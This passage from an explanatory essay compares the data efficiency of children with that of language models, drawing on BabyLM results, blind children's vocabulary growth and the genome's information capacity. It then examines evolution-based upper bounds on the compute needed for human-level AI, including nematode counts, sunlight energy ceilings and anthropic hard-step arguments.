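| BLiMP, GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million words | 81 | 50 |
| BLiMP, leading entries (2026) | 10 million words | 67 to 73 | 50 |
| World knowledge, best entry (2026) | 100 million words | 60 | 50 |
| Tracking objects as they move (2026) | 10 million words | 17 to 29 | about 20 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (2026) | 10 million words | 36 to 41 | 37.5 |

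The competition's rules and ranking method can explain the lower BLiMP scores in 2026 without any decline in the field. Teams in 2024 could repeat their training data without limit, and the leaderboard ranks entries by their average over nine metrics, two of which measure how closely a model matches human reading and word learning.

Small models do best on grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Small models have a more serious weakness in learning new tasks on the spot. The organisers considered testing models with prompts alone, without examples or further training, but concluded that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 30 times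 as much language as a five-year-old has heard, yet Frank points out that even a child who has heard relatively little can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that a boy in Australia wore for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of the video, about 1 percent of his waking life over that period, and matched 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained the network to give similar internal codes to frames and utterances that occurred together, and different codes to those that didn't.

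The network then had to match a word, such as "ball", to one of four frames from the same child's videos. It picked the right one 62 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent. So a fairly generic learner can connect some words with objects from a tiny amount of natural experience. But the test covered only 22 categories, and the network's score fell to 35 percent on pictures of 64 kinds of object from outside the videos. A two-year-old easily recognises familiar kinds of object in new pictures, and can also talk, which the network can't do.

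### Sight and the other senses

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that children only seem to learn from less data because people count words and ignore vision. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2e7 ≈ 1.2e15 bytes.

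A model trained on 1e13 tokens at two bytes each gets 2e13 bytes, about a fiftieth as much. In later talks he assumed one byte per fibre per second, which gives a total of 1.2e14 bytes, and compared it with the roughly 1e14 bytes of text used to train a newer model. The lower rate is probably more accurate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings in guinea pigs that a human eye sends around 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes.

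Both totals measure how much the nerves carry, but a learner may be able to use only a little of it. The two ears together have about 60,000 nerve fibres, which at one byte per fibre per second carry 480,000 bits a second. But Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys only about 39 bits a second. Vision is also highly redundant, since most of what a child sees was there a second ago.

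Children born blind provide a more direct test. They receive none of the data in LeCun's total, but they learn to talk. Erin Campbell, Robin Casillas and Elika Bergelson studied 40 blind children in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (2024) and found that their vocabularies were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation. They knew much the same kinds of words as sighted children. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on roughly the same schedule as hearing children learn speech. So neither vision nor hearing is necessary for learning a language, as long as the child can perceive the language in some form.

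This makes the quantity of visual data a poor explanation for the gap in language learning. If 1e14 bytes of vision substituted for trillions of words, losing them should delay a child's language by far more than half a year. It doesn't show that a child could learn language without any senses. Blind children handle objects, move around and hear what happens when they drop things, and nobody has found a child who learned language from text alone.

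Experiments with models haven't revealed a large benefit from images either. BabyLM had a track for models that learned from text and pictures, and in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 the better of these baselines averaged 56 percent on language tasks, compared with 63 percent for the best text-only baseline. The comparison is imperfect because half the words in the picture track were image captions. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the supplied image data may have held models back. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers dropped the track from the latest round. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and two other universities now run a separate challenge with head-camera video. Meta's *Leaderboard* tests each model on words from its own training vocabulary.

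Animals and machines may need similar amounts of data to learn to see. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared newly hatched chicks with standard networks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). Chicks raised in bare chambers, where they saw a single object, could recognise it from new angles. Networks trained on simulated views from inside such a chamber learned to do the same. The task is narrow, but the chicks' inheritance gave them no obvious advantage in data.

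### Interaction and attention

Children choose some of their own examples by asking questions, pointing at things and looking away when they are bored. In theory, this can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The earlier spam rule marks an email if more than a fraction t of its letters are capitals. If the fractions in incoming mail are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner that waits for random labelled emails needs about 300 to find t to within 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A learner that can make up emails and ask for their labels needs only seven, because it can start with one that is half capitals and halve the remaining range with each answer.

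Savings on this scale depend on the problem. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however well chosen the question, and for some rules there is no input to ask about that would split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If only one input in a million satisfies the rule, even the best questions eliminate only one input at a time.

There is good evidence that interaction matters to how animals and infants learn. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around a drum and pulled the other in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) gave nine-month-old American infants about five hours with Mandarin speakers. These infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, while others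 who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning.

It is less clear that interaction explains a factor of 100,000. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them and still become fluent. Other studies found that overheard speech has limited effects on English-speaking children, so communities may differ in how children learn.

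The style of speech that adults use with children makes no consistent difference to language models. Networks trained on 4.3 million words of such speech did no better on BLiMP than networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what children hear.

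In 2025 BabyLM let entrants train with a larger model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the student model completed stories and the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. Fewer than a million words of this exchange improved the student's storytelling and object tracking about as much as training on 100 million tokens would have. Across all tasks, however, plain training on text still produced better models. Choosing training examples by the model's own uncertainty also helped, and worked better than easy-to-hard orderings designed by people. These gains are useful, but the results so far don't suggest that they add up to several orders of magnitude.

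### What the genome can hold

The remaining explanation is that children start with a lot of built-in structure. Noam Chomsky argued from the 1960s onward that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, and that children settle on the right one because inborn constraints exclude most of the others. Bazin and colleagues argue that claims that language models have refuted this are overstated, because models trained on about as much language as a child hears still fall short on the constructions at issue. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed.

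Deaf children in Nicaragua provide striking evidence for inborn structure. When new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s, they had no common sign language, only the gestures each had used at home. Within a few years they had developed one, and younger children who joined later made its grammar more systematic, so both groups ended up with more structure than their input had contained.

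The pseudonymous essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that an inductive bias is knowledge a learner starts with, so acquiring it takes resources, as with any other knowledge. It adds that engineers train fairly unstructured networks on enormous amounts of data because they are bad at writing such knowledge down by hand. In animals, including humans, natural selection supplies this knowledge over many generations, and the genome has to carry it.

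The human genome, with about 3.1 billion base pairs, can hold at most 775 megabytes. The exact sequence of most of it probably doesn't matter. Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) compared the genomes of different mammals and estimated that selection preserves only 8.2 percent of ours. That leaves about 64 megabytes to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain, although many genes serve several organs.

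Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019) that an adult English speaker knows about 12.5 million bits of language. Nearly all of it concerns words, especially their meanings, and very little concerns grammar. If text carries about five bits per word, 100 million words contain 500 million bits, or 40 times that estimate. By this rough count, a child's input could contain enough information. The difficulty is extracting it, and the genome could help with that.

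### How fast selection adds information

The geneticist Motoo Kimura asked in 1961 how quickly natural selection could have put information into genomes. Suppose one organism in a million carries a useful gene variant. Without selection, it would have one chance in a million of eventually taking over the population, so when selection spreads it to the whole population, the genome gains log2(1,000,000), or about 20, bits of information.

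For the old variants to be replaced, the organisms that carry them must die early or leave fewer offspring. In a simple model, these losses add up to about 14 times the size of the population (the factor is ln(1,000,000)), spread over many generations. If a species can lose a fifth of its population to selection in each generation, the replacement takes about 69 generations. Selection then adds 0.29 bits per generation to the genome, whatever frequency the variant starts from. Kimura calculated that our ancestors had accumulated about 1e8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in this way since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago.

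Robert Worden applied similar reasoning to the mind in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He argued that selection adds at most a few bits per generation to the whole organism, and only a fraction of a bit to any one part. By his estimate, the design of the human brain can differ from that of the chimpanzee brain by at most 5 kilobytes. He thought this was too little for a dedicated language faculty, unless that faculty relied heavily on abilities that apes already had.

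These limits depend on the model. David MacKay showed in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) that sexual reproduction can make selection much faster. Suppose 1e8 positions in the genome each hold a good or a bad letter, that each good letter adds equally to fitness, and that recombination shuffles them thoroughly. If half the letters are good, the number of good ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about 5,000. The fittest half of the population then has about 4,000 more good letters than average, so if only that half reproduces, one generation of selection adds about 4,000 good letters to the average genome. In MacKay's model, the gain per generation is proportional to the square root of the genome's size, compared with about one bit without sex.

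Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik derived a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measure information by how far selection moves a population from the mix of genes that would be likely by chance. The rate at which this information accumulates can't exceed the population size times the cost of selection, whatever the forms of selection, mutation and recombination. For a population of 10,000 and a cost equivalent to 0.1 bits per individual, the limit is 1,000 bits per generation. Over the roughly 300,000 generations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, that allows up to 3e8 bits, or nearly 40 megabytes. This is thousands of times Worden's figure, though a population may accumulate far less than the limit.

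Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter estimate. They differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage. Recording the position and new letter of each change takes about 10.5 bits, or 23 megabytes for all of them. If only 8.2 percent of them fall where the sequence matters, the total shrinks to about 2 megabytes. Insertions and duplications add to this, while many changes have no effect even in important regions. So whatever makes human children better learners than young chimpanzees probably fits in a few megabytes of changes to a much older genome.

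### A small genome and a large brain

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that the genome can't contain a wiring diagram of the human brain. Naming one neuron out of 1e11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 1e14 synapses would take 3.7e15 bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could easily store such a list for its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Larger brains have to grow from compact rules, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

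In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador used two neural networks to imitate how a genome encodes the brain's wiring. The large network performed a task, and the small one acted as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a short binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them. In each "generation", the large network learned its task, and the researchers trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could. They then used the small network to set the starting connections of a new large network.

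On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the small network had about 320 times fewer parameters than the large one. A newly generated large network recognised about 94 percent of the digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained one. On harder image tasks, networks that had passed through the bottleneck also learned related new tasks faster. The researchers think that compression discards details specific to one dataset and keeps more widely useful structure. The compression ratio is still far below the 600,000 that a brain would need, and recognising digits is a very simple ability.

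A strong inductive bias can take very little space, because a short rule can exclude an enormous number of possibilities. Suppose each of a million points in an image feeds into each of a million outputs, and each of the 1e12 connections can have a different strength. At 16 bits per strength and 1 percent error, the formula for finite classes gives a requirement of about 1e15 examples. A line or two of code can restrict each output to a 3-by-3 patch around the same position, with the same nine strengths everywhere. Those nine strengths take up 144 bits, and the same formula then gives about 10,000 examples.

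A short rule saves data only if it suits the task. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, which works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Another equally short rule might have excluded every good solution. Evolution may therefore have supplied mainly a well-chosen set of restrictions and preferences rather than a large store of facts, and we can infer little from the size of the genome about how much data they save.

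Researchers have begun to build such preferences into networks on purpose. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) trained a network on many artificial languages so that it would expect certain kinds of pattern. It could then learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, as people can. After training on several million words of English from conversations with children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. Charpentier and colleagues report that one BabyLM team found that starting with artificial languages helped with English grammar too. Nobody has yet found a starting point that lets a network reach a child's command of language from 100 million words.

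### What human data efficiency bounds

Human children show that a learner can reach human-level language with at most about 100 million words, plus ordinary experience of the world. Like the estimates of the brain's computation, this is an upper bound on what is required. It applies to a learner that starts as a child does, with a human genome and a working cell to read it.

People who learned from the least data give the tightest bound on how much is needed. Children who hear 100,000 words a month have heard only about 6 million by the age of five, which lowers the bound on words. Blind children learn without the 1e14 bytes of visual data, so that data isn't necessary. The two reductions may not both apply to the same child, because a blind child may depend more on conversation than a sighted child does. Bounding both together would require evidence from a person who had little language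 input and little vision.

The figure of 100 million words doesn't apply to a learner without that inheritance. If we assume only that some program the size of the genome can do the task, the earlier calculation allows for about 4e11 examples. A language model starts pre-training with few built-in preferences and has to learn the equivalent of a child's inheritance as well as the language, so its trillions of tokens are not directly comparable with a child's millions of words. A pre-trained model that learns a new task from three examples in a prompt is more like the child.

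An engineer who wanted to match a child's efficiency would therefore need another way to supply what the child inherits. The genome's sequence fits in 775 megabytes, and the part that matters is probably much smaller, but finding a short description can take a great deal of compute.

A child's 100 million words are not a minimum either. Children were under no particular selection pressure to learn from fewer words, since talking takes little effort and childhood is long. A designer could also give a machine a dictionary and a grammar at the start, which no genome does. The machine would then start with most of Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits.

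## Evolution's total computation as an upper limit

The lifetime estimate of about 1e24 FLOP assumes that someone already has a design as good as a newborn's brain. Natural selection produced that design without foresight, so engineers could in principle find one the same way, by simulating animals that vary, compete and reproduce. If they repeated all the computation in evolution's history, they should end up with something about as intelligent as a human. Evolution's total would then be an upper bound on the compute required, including the search for a design, and engineers wouldn't need to know how the brain learns.

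*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. One, which goes back to Hans Moravec, compares intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. In this version, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The other version, the only one that leads to an estimate in FLOP, is that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers would produce results like evolution's own.

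### Counting nervous systems

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which multiplies the time since the first neurons evolved by the combined computation rate of all nervous systems.

- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably date from when animals split off from other complex life, about 6e8 years ago. That is roughly 2e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16.
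- **Rate.** Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any moment. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra allows 1e4 FLOP/s for each worm. For 1e21 worms, this comes to 1e25 FLOP/s.

The product is 1e41 FLOP. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, today's seven or eight billion humans would add a similar amount, but the population was far smaller for most of human history. Populations of tiny animals have probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

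Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They gave each of the world's 1e19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 1e5, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons. Simulating a neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s, in models that treat groups of neurons as units, to about 1e10 FLOP/s, in models that represent a neuron's many compartments. They concluded that a computer would need to sustain 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year.

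Their range, multiplied by the number of seconds in a year, gives a total of 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The lower end appears to be an error, because simulating 1e25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billion times faster than real time, takes 1e34 FLOP/s, not 1e31. Correcting this raises the lower end of the total to 3e41 FLOP, slightly more than Cotra's estimate.

Cotra's figure is low because it assumes a very cheap simulation. A nematode with 302 neurons gets about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The simplest models of individual neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison take 1,000 FLOP/s, which would raise Cotra's total to 3e42. The Hodgkin-Huxley model would raise it to about 4e45. Her choice of animal matters too. A fruit fly's brain has around 50 million synapses, so at 1 FLOP/s per synapse, 1e19 insects of that kind would perform 5e26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as the nematodes. (Shulman and Bostrom chose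 their insect figure to be on the high side, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons.)

### Why engineers might need less

Natural selection didn't optimize specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn pays off. Much of evolution's computation also went into other things, such as the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, because earlier failures didn't make them less likely.

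Engineers could avoid much of this waste. They could set gradually harder tests, and stop testing a simulated animal once its abilities were clear instead of running its brain for a whole lifetime. Cotra adds that they could use smaller populations. The number of nematodes depends on the available food and space, not on how many an efficient search would need. Survival in nature is also a noisy measure of an animal's abilities, since a clever animal can still die in a flood.

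Nobody knows how much compute all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce 1e41 FLOP to between 1e36 and 1e16. One H100 chip can do 1e16 FLOP in about ten seconds, so the lowest figure seems too low to be plausible.

Existing AI provides some evidence that the savings are large. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*, used about 1e23 FLOP in training. Cotra notes that this is less than one second of evolution's computation and that, judging by evolution's record, it should produce only the abilities of the first animals with neurons. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at just under 1e27 FLOP, or about a hundred seconds of evolution's computation. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, and AlphaStar started by imitating human games, so their training compute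 leaves out some of the work that made their training data possible.

### Simulating the environment

Brains can't evolve without an environment, because what neurons do depends on what the animal senses, and its survival depends on what happens around it. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only the computation in neurons and leaves out the complex environment. He thinks this could make her estimate too low by many orders of magnitude.

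Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collect several attempts to estimate this. Two use examples from Sempere. The video game *Minecraft* runs on hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a model of Earth's atmosphere ran on a supercomputer capable of about 4e13 FLOP/s. In another attempt, the blogger Meandering Moose assumed one FLOP/s for each atom in 1e10 people, then multiplied by a million to cover everything else. The table adds two intermediate cases.

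| Environment | FLOP over 1e16 seconds |
|---|---|
| One *Minecraft* world | 5e27 |
| One model of the atmosphere | 4e29 |
| As much computation as the nematodes' brains | 1e41 |
| A *Minecraft* world for every nematode | 5e48 |
| Atoms, at one FLOP per second each | 1e60 |

The first two rows add practically nothing to 1e41, but neither environment is detailed enough for a worm to live in. A weather model, for example, divides the air into blocks many kilometres wide. The third row allows each nematode 1e4 FLOP/s, enough to update a hundred quantities, such as temperature and nearby food, ten times a second at ten FLOP each. No one knows whether intelligence could evolve in such a simple world. Even the last row is probably too low for a molecular simulation, because atoms interact, so the compute needed grows faster than the number of atoms.

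Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and many AI programs already learn in simple game worlds or by proving theorems. Robots could learn in the real world, but Shulman and Bostrom think robots large enough to see, learning in real time, might take millions of years to repeat important developments.

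These are good reasons to expect that an environment that takes little compute to simulate would work, but they weaken the argument from evolution's success, because evolution succeeded on the real Earth. Any estimate that replaces Earth with a simpler world depends on speculation about what evolution needed rather than on what it used. Partly for this reason, Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to estimate the simplest sufficient environment after about 15 hours.

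### Bodies and earlier life

Selection acts on whole animals, which grow from a single cell under the control of their genes. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that a rerun of evolution would need simulated bodies to connect brains to the environment. She says it would also need a way to represent the huge range of brain designs evolution could try, including different wiring patterns and brains that change structure as they grow. She doesn't estimate how much compute this would take.

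A rough calculation shows that including gene activity could greatly increase the estimate of evolution's total computation. An adult *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells. If simulating the gene activity in each cell took as much computation as simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, about 1e6 FLOP/s, each worm would need 1e9 FLOP/s instead of 1e4, and evolution's total would be 1e46 FLOP. Cotra acknowledges that for the earliest animals, simulating DNA might take more computation than simulating neurons.

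Life before neurons raises the same issue on a larger scale. There are about 5e30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms today. A population of that size would have performed about 5e47 FLOP over 3.5 billion years if each organism performed one FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers don't have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. If the important developments for intelligence are in the structure of nervous systems, a simulation can start with working neurons. They also cite the computer scientist Eric Baum's contrary view that some relevant developments came before nervous systems, including a way of organising the genome that made later evolution more effective. Engineers who started with neurons would have to supply a good substitute for that way of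 organising the genome.

### Animals outside the human line

Most of the animals in Cotra's count were not our ancestors. The nematodes alive in the last 500 million years belong to a separate branch, and so do the insects that Shulman and Bostrom counted. Over that period our own ancestors were fish, early land vertebrates and mammals, with larger brains but much smaller populations. If a typical ancestral species had 1e10 members, each with a brain that performed 1e10 FLOP/s, together they would have performed 1e20 FLOP/s, or 1e36 FLOP over the whole period. That is a hundred thousand times less than Cotra's total.

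Unlike the previous objections, this one leaves the upper bound valid, because including irrelevant computation only makes the bound looser. We also can't be sure that all the other animals were irrelevant. Some were predators, prey or competitors, and they created much of the pressure on our ancestors to become cleverer. A simulation that left them out would need another source of that pressure.

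### A ceiling from sunlight

Another approach avoids counting animals. Life runs mostly on sunlight, so the energy that reaches Earth limits how much computation organisms can have performed. Erdil's ceiling of 1e45 FLOP, which has appeared several times already, comes from this approach. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps:

1. Earth absorbs and re-emits about 4e24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, the Landauer limit for erasing a bit is 3e-23 joules, so this energy could pay for about 1e47 erasures a year.
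3. Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three more.
5. Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit, which takes off four or five.
6. Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which takes off another two or three.

Erdil settles on a total reduction of about 11 orders of magnitude, to 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. Only the temperature correction follows directly from physics, and the others are rough judgments. With that correction alone, the ceiling would be 1e54 bit erasures.

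Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this ceiling by assuming that a joule of sunlight produces no more computation than a joule used by a person. They give upper bounds of 6e40 FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2e40 at that of the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's estimate of 1e41. They published the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and these totals don't follow from the inputs they describe. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight at 4e24 joules a year would allow 2e47 FLOP. A body that uses about 100 watts gets a fifth as much from each joule, which gives 4e46. Both results are far above Cotra's estimate, so they don't tighten it.

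A better use of their idea is to follow the energy through the food chain. Plants and algae store about a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If animals eat a tenth of that and their nervous systems use a twentieth of what they eat, the figure falls from 2e47 to 1e42. The last two fractions are guesses, but the result is only ten times Cotra's total, which suggests that her count of animals isn't wildly low. Both calculations rely on similar assumptions about how much computation nervous tissue performs, so if those assumptions are wrong, both results are too.

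The energy budget also shows how impractical 1e41 FLOP is. An H100 chip performs at most about 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, performing Cotra's total would take all the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 18,000 years. Ahuja and Schmidt also observe that simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself, so a limit on the computation organisms performed doesn't limit the energy needed to simulate the world they lived in.

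### Whether Earth was lucky

Even a perfect count would measure only the computation that one successful history used. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in 1e1000 planets that have life. If the universe is large enough, it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on one of those planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this possibility "Hard Intelligence" and contrast it with a world in which most planets with life produce intelligence. We can't easily tell which is true from the fact that intelligence evolved here, because observers would see the same thing in both cases, which is called an observation selection effect.

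The effect matters because engineers can't replay Earth's exact history of mutations and accidents, so they would need a new run, which might fail. Erdil asks in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* whether the total should be divided by the probability of success. If one run in a million succeeded, engineers would need about a million runs, and the total would rise from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. If the probability were 1 in 1e1000, the bound would be useless.

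How much we should worry depends partly on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails.
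- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, and the two are equally likely again.

Under the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary argument is fairly safe. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so our existence is strong evidence against Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this evidence would outweigh even evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, and one reason to think so is that we see no signs of aliens.

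Many people find it suspicious that the self-indication assumption, a rule of reasoning, can settle a question about biology almost without evidence. Another strange consequence is that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Erdil rejects the assumption. Without it, we need evidence that is not distorted by the selection effect.

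### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees only that whatever intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors. If the same thing also evolved a second time, or in a different branch, it probably wasn't extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom use this to argue that much of animal intelligence is easy to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

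This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. That ancestor might also have had some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but all depend on light-sensitive proteins and control genes that a shared ancestor already had.

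The step from crow to human is another gap, since human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. That may be only weak evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to reach that level tends to occupy the niche a second would need. Shulman's slides on the subject list three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. It may be a hard step from the level of a crow, chimpanzee or octopus. Or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we observe only because we wouldn't exist without it.

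### What the timing of evolution shows

The timing of evolution on Earth provides some further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in the 1980s that the time intelligence took to evolve here, about 4 billion years, is surprisingly close to the total time for which the planet can support life. He put that total at about 10 billion years, though more recent estimates are about 5.5 billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in Earth's history. If it typically took much longer, we could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened to evolve unusually fast, and probably towards the end of that planet's habitable period. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

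His model assumes that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to open one after another by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the attempts that succeed, a lock that usually takes 10 hours will seem to take about as long as one that usually takes 100, because both had to open within the hour. We therefore can't tell from the dates of the steps how hard each one was, but we can estimate how many there were.

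Given that all the hard steps happened in time, their dates are spread randomly over the habitable period. If Earth has 1.1 of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, they all fell in the first 80 percent of that period. The probability of this is 0.8^*n* for *n* steps, which is 21 percent for seven steps (the figure Hanson obtained), about 1 percent for 20, and 2e-10 for 100. So luck may have helped our ancestors past a few hard steps, but it probably didn't speed up evolution at hundreds of points.

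The model also indicates where the hard steps are likely to be. Five hard steps would typically be about 900 million years apart, and Erdil points out that apes became humans far too quickly for that change to look like one of them. If the change could only have started with apes, it had no more than about 10 million years to happen, and the chance of such a short wait is about 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion, that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They allow for one because the step might have been possible in many kinds of animal for a very long time before it happened in our lineage.

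A comment in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses the model to estimate how much the selection effect could add to the compute required. If there are *N* hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of completing them all by about 2^*N*, as long as that chance is small. Hanson's work on why we see no aliens suggests that about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space. Evolution would need about 10^(20/*N*) times as long to raise those odds to roughly even.

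| Hard steps | Extra time needed | Cotra's total with extra time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e20 times as long | 1e61 |
| 3 | 5 million times as long | 5e47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times as long | 2e44 |
| 10 | 100 times as long | 1e43 |

More steps mean a smaller correction because one long run keeps the results of each completed step, while separate short runs have to start again. Running 1e20 short simulations in parallel would take 1e20 times as much compute however many steps there were. Ahuja and Schmidt report a correction of up to six orders of magnitude from this reasoning. They note that it disappears if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years, since that was too short for a hard step. It also disappears if all the hard steps came before the first neurons, because a simulation can start after them.

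The timing argument doesn't rule out one kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems usually evolve quickly, but only one kind in a billion can develop into a human brain, and whichever kind appears first prevents the others from evolving. On most planets, such a brain would then never evolve. On the few where it did, the dates would be the same as if no luck had been involved, so this luck couldn't be detected from Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility, and add that engineers could at least abandon a bad design and try another.

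### When 1e41 is an upper bound

Cotra's total is an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI if all of these assumptions hold:

- About 1e4 FLOP/s is enough to reproduce what matters in a nematode's nervous system, and the same approach works for larger brains.
- Engineers can start with working neurons and a good way for genes to specify brains.
- An environment and simulated bodies that use much less computation than the brains can still favour intelligence.
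- Once nervous systems existed, human-level intelligence was a fairly likely result.

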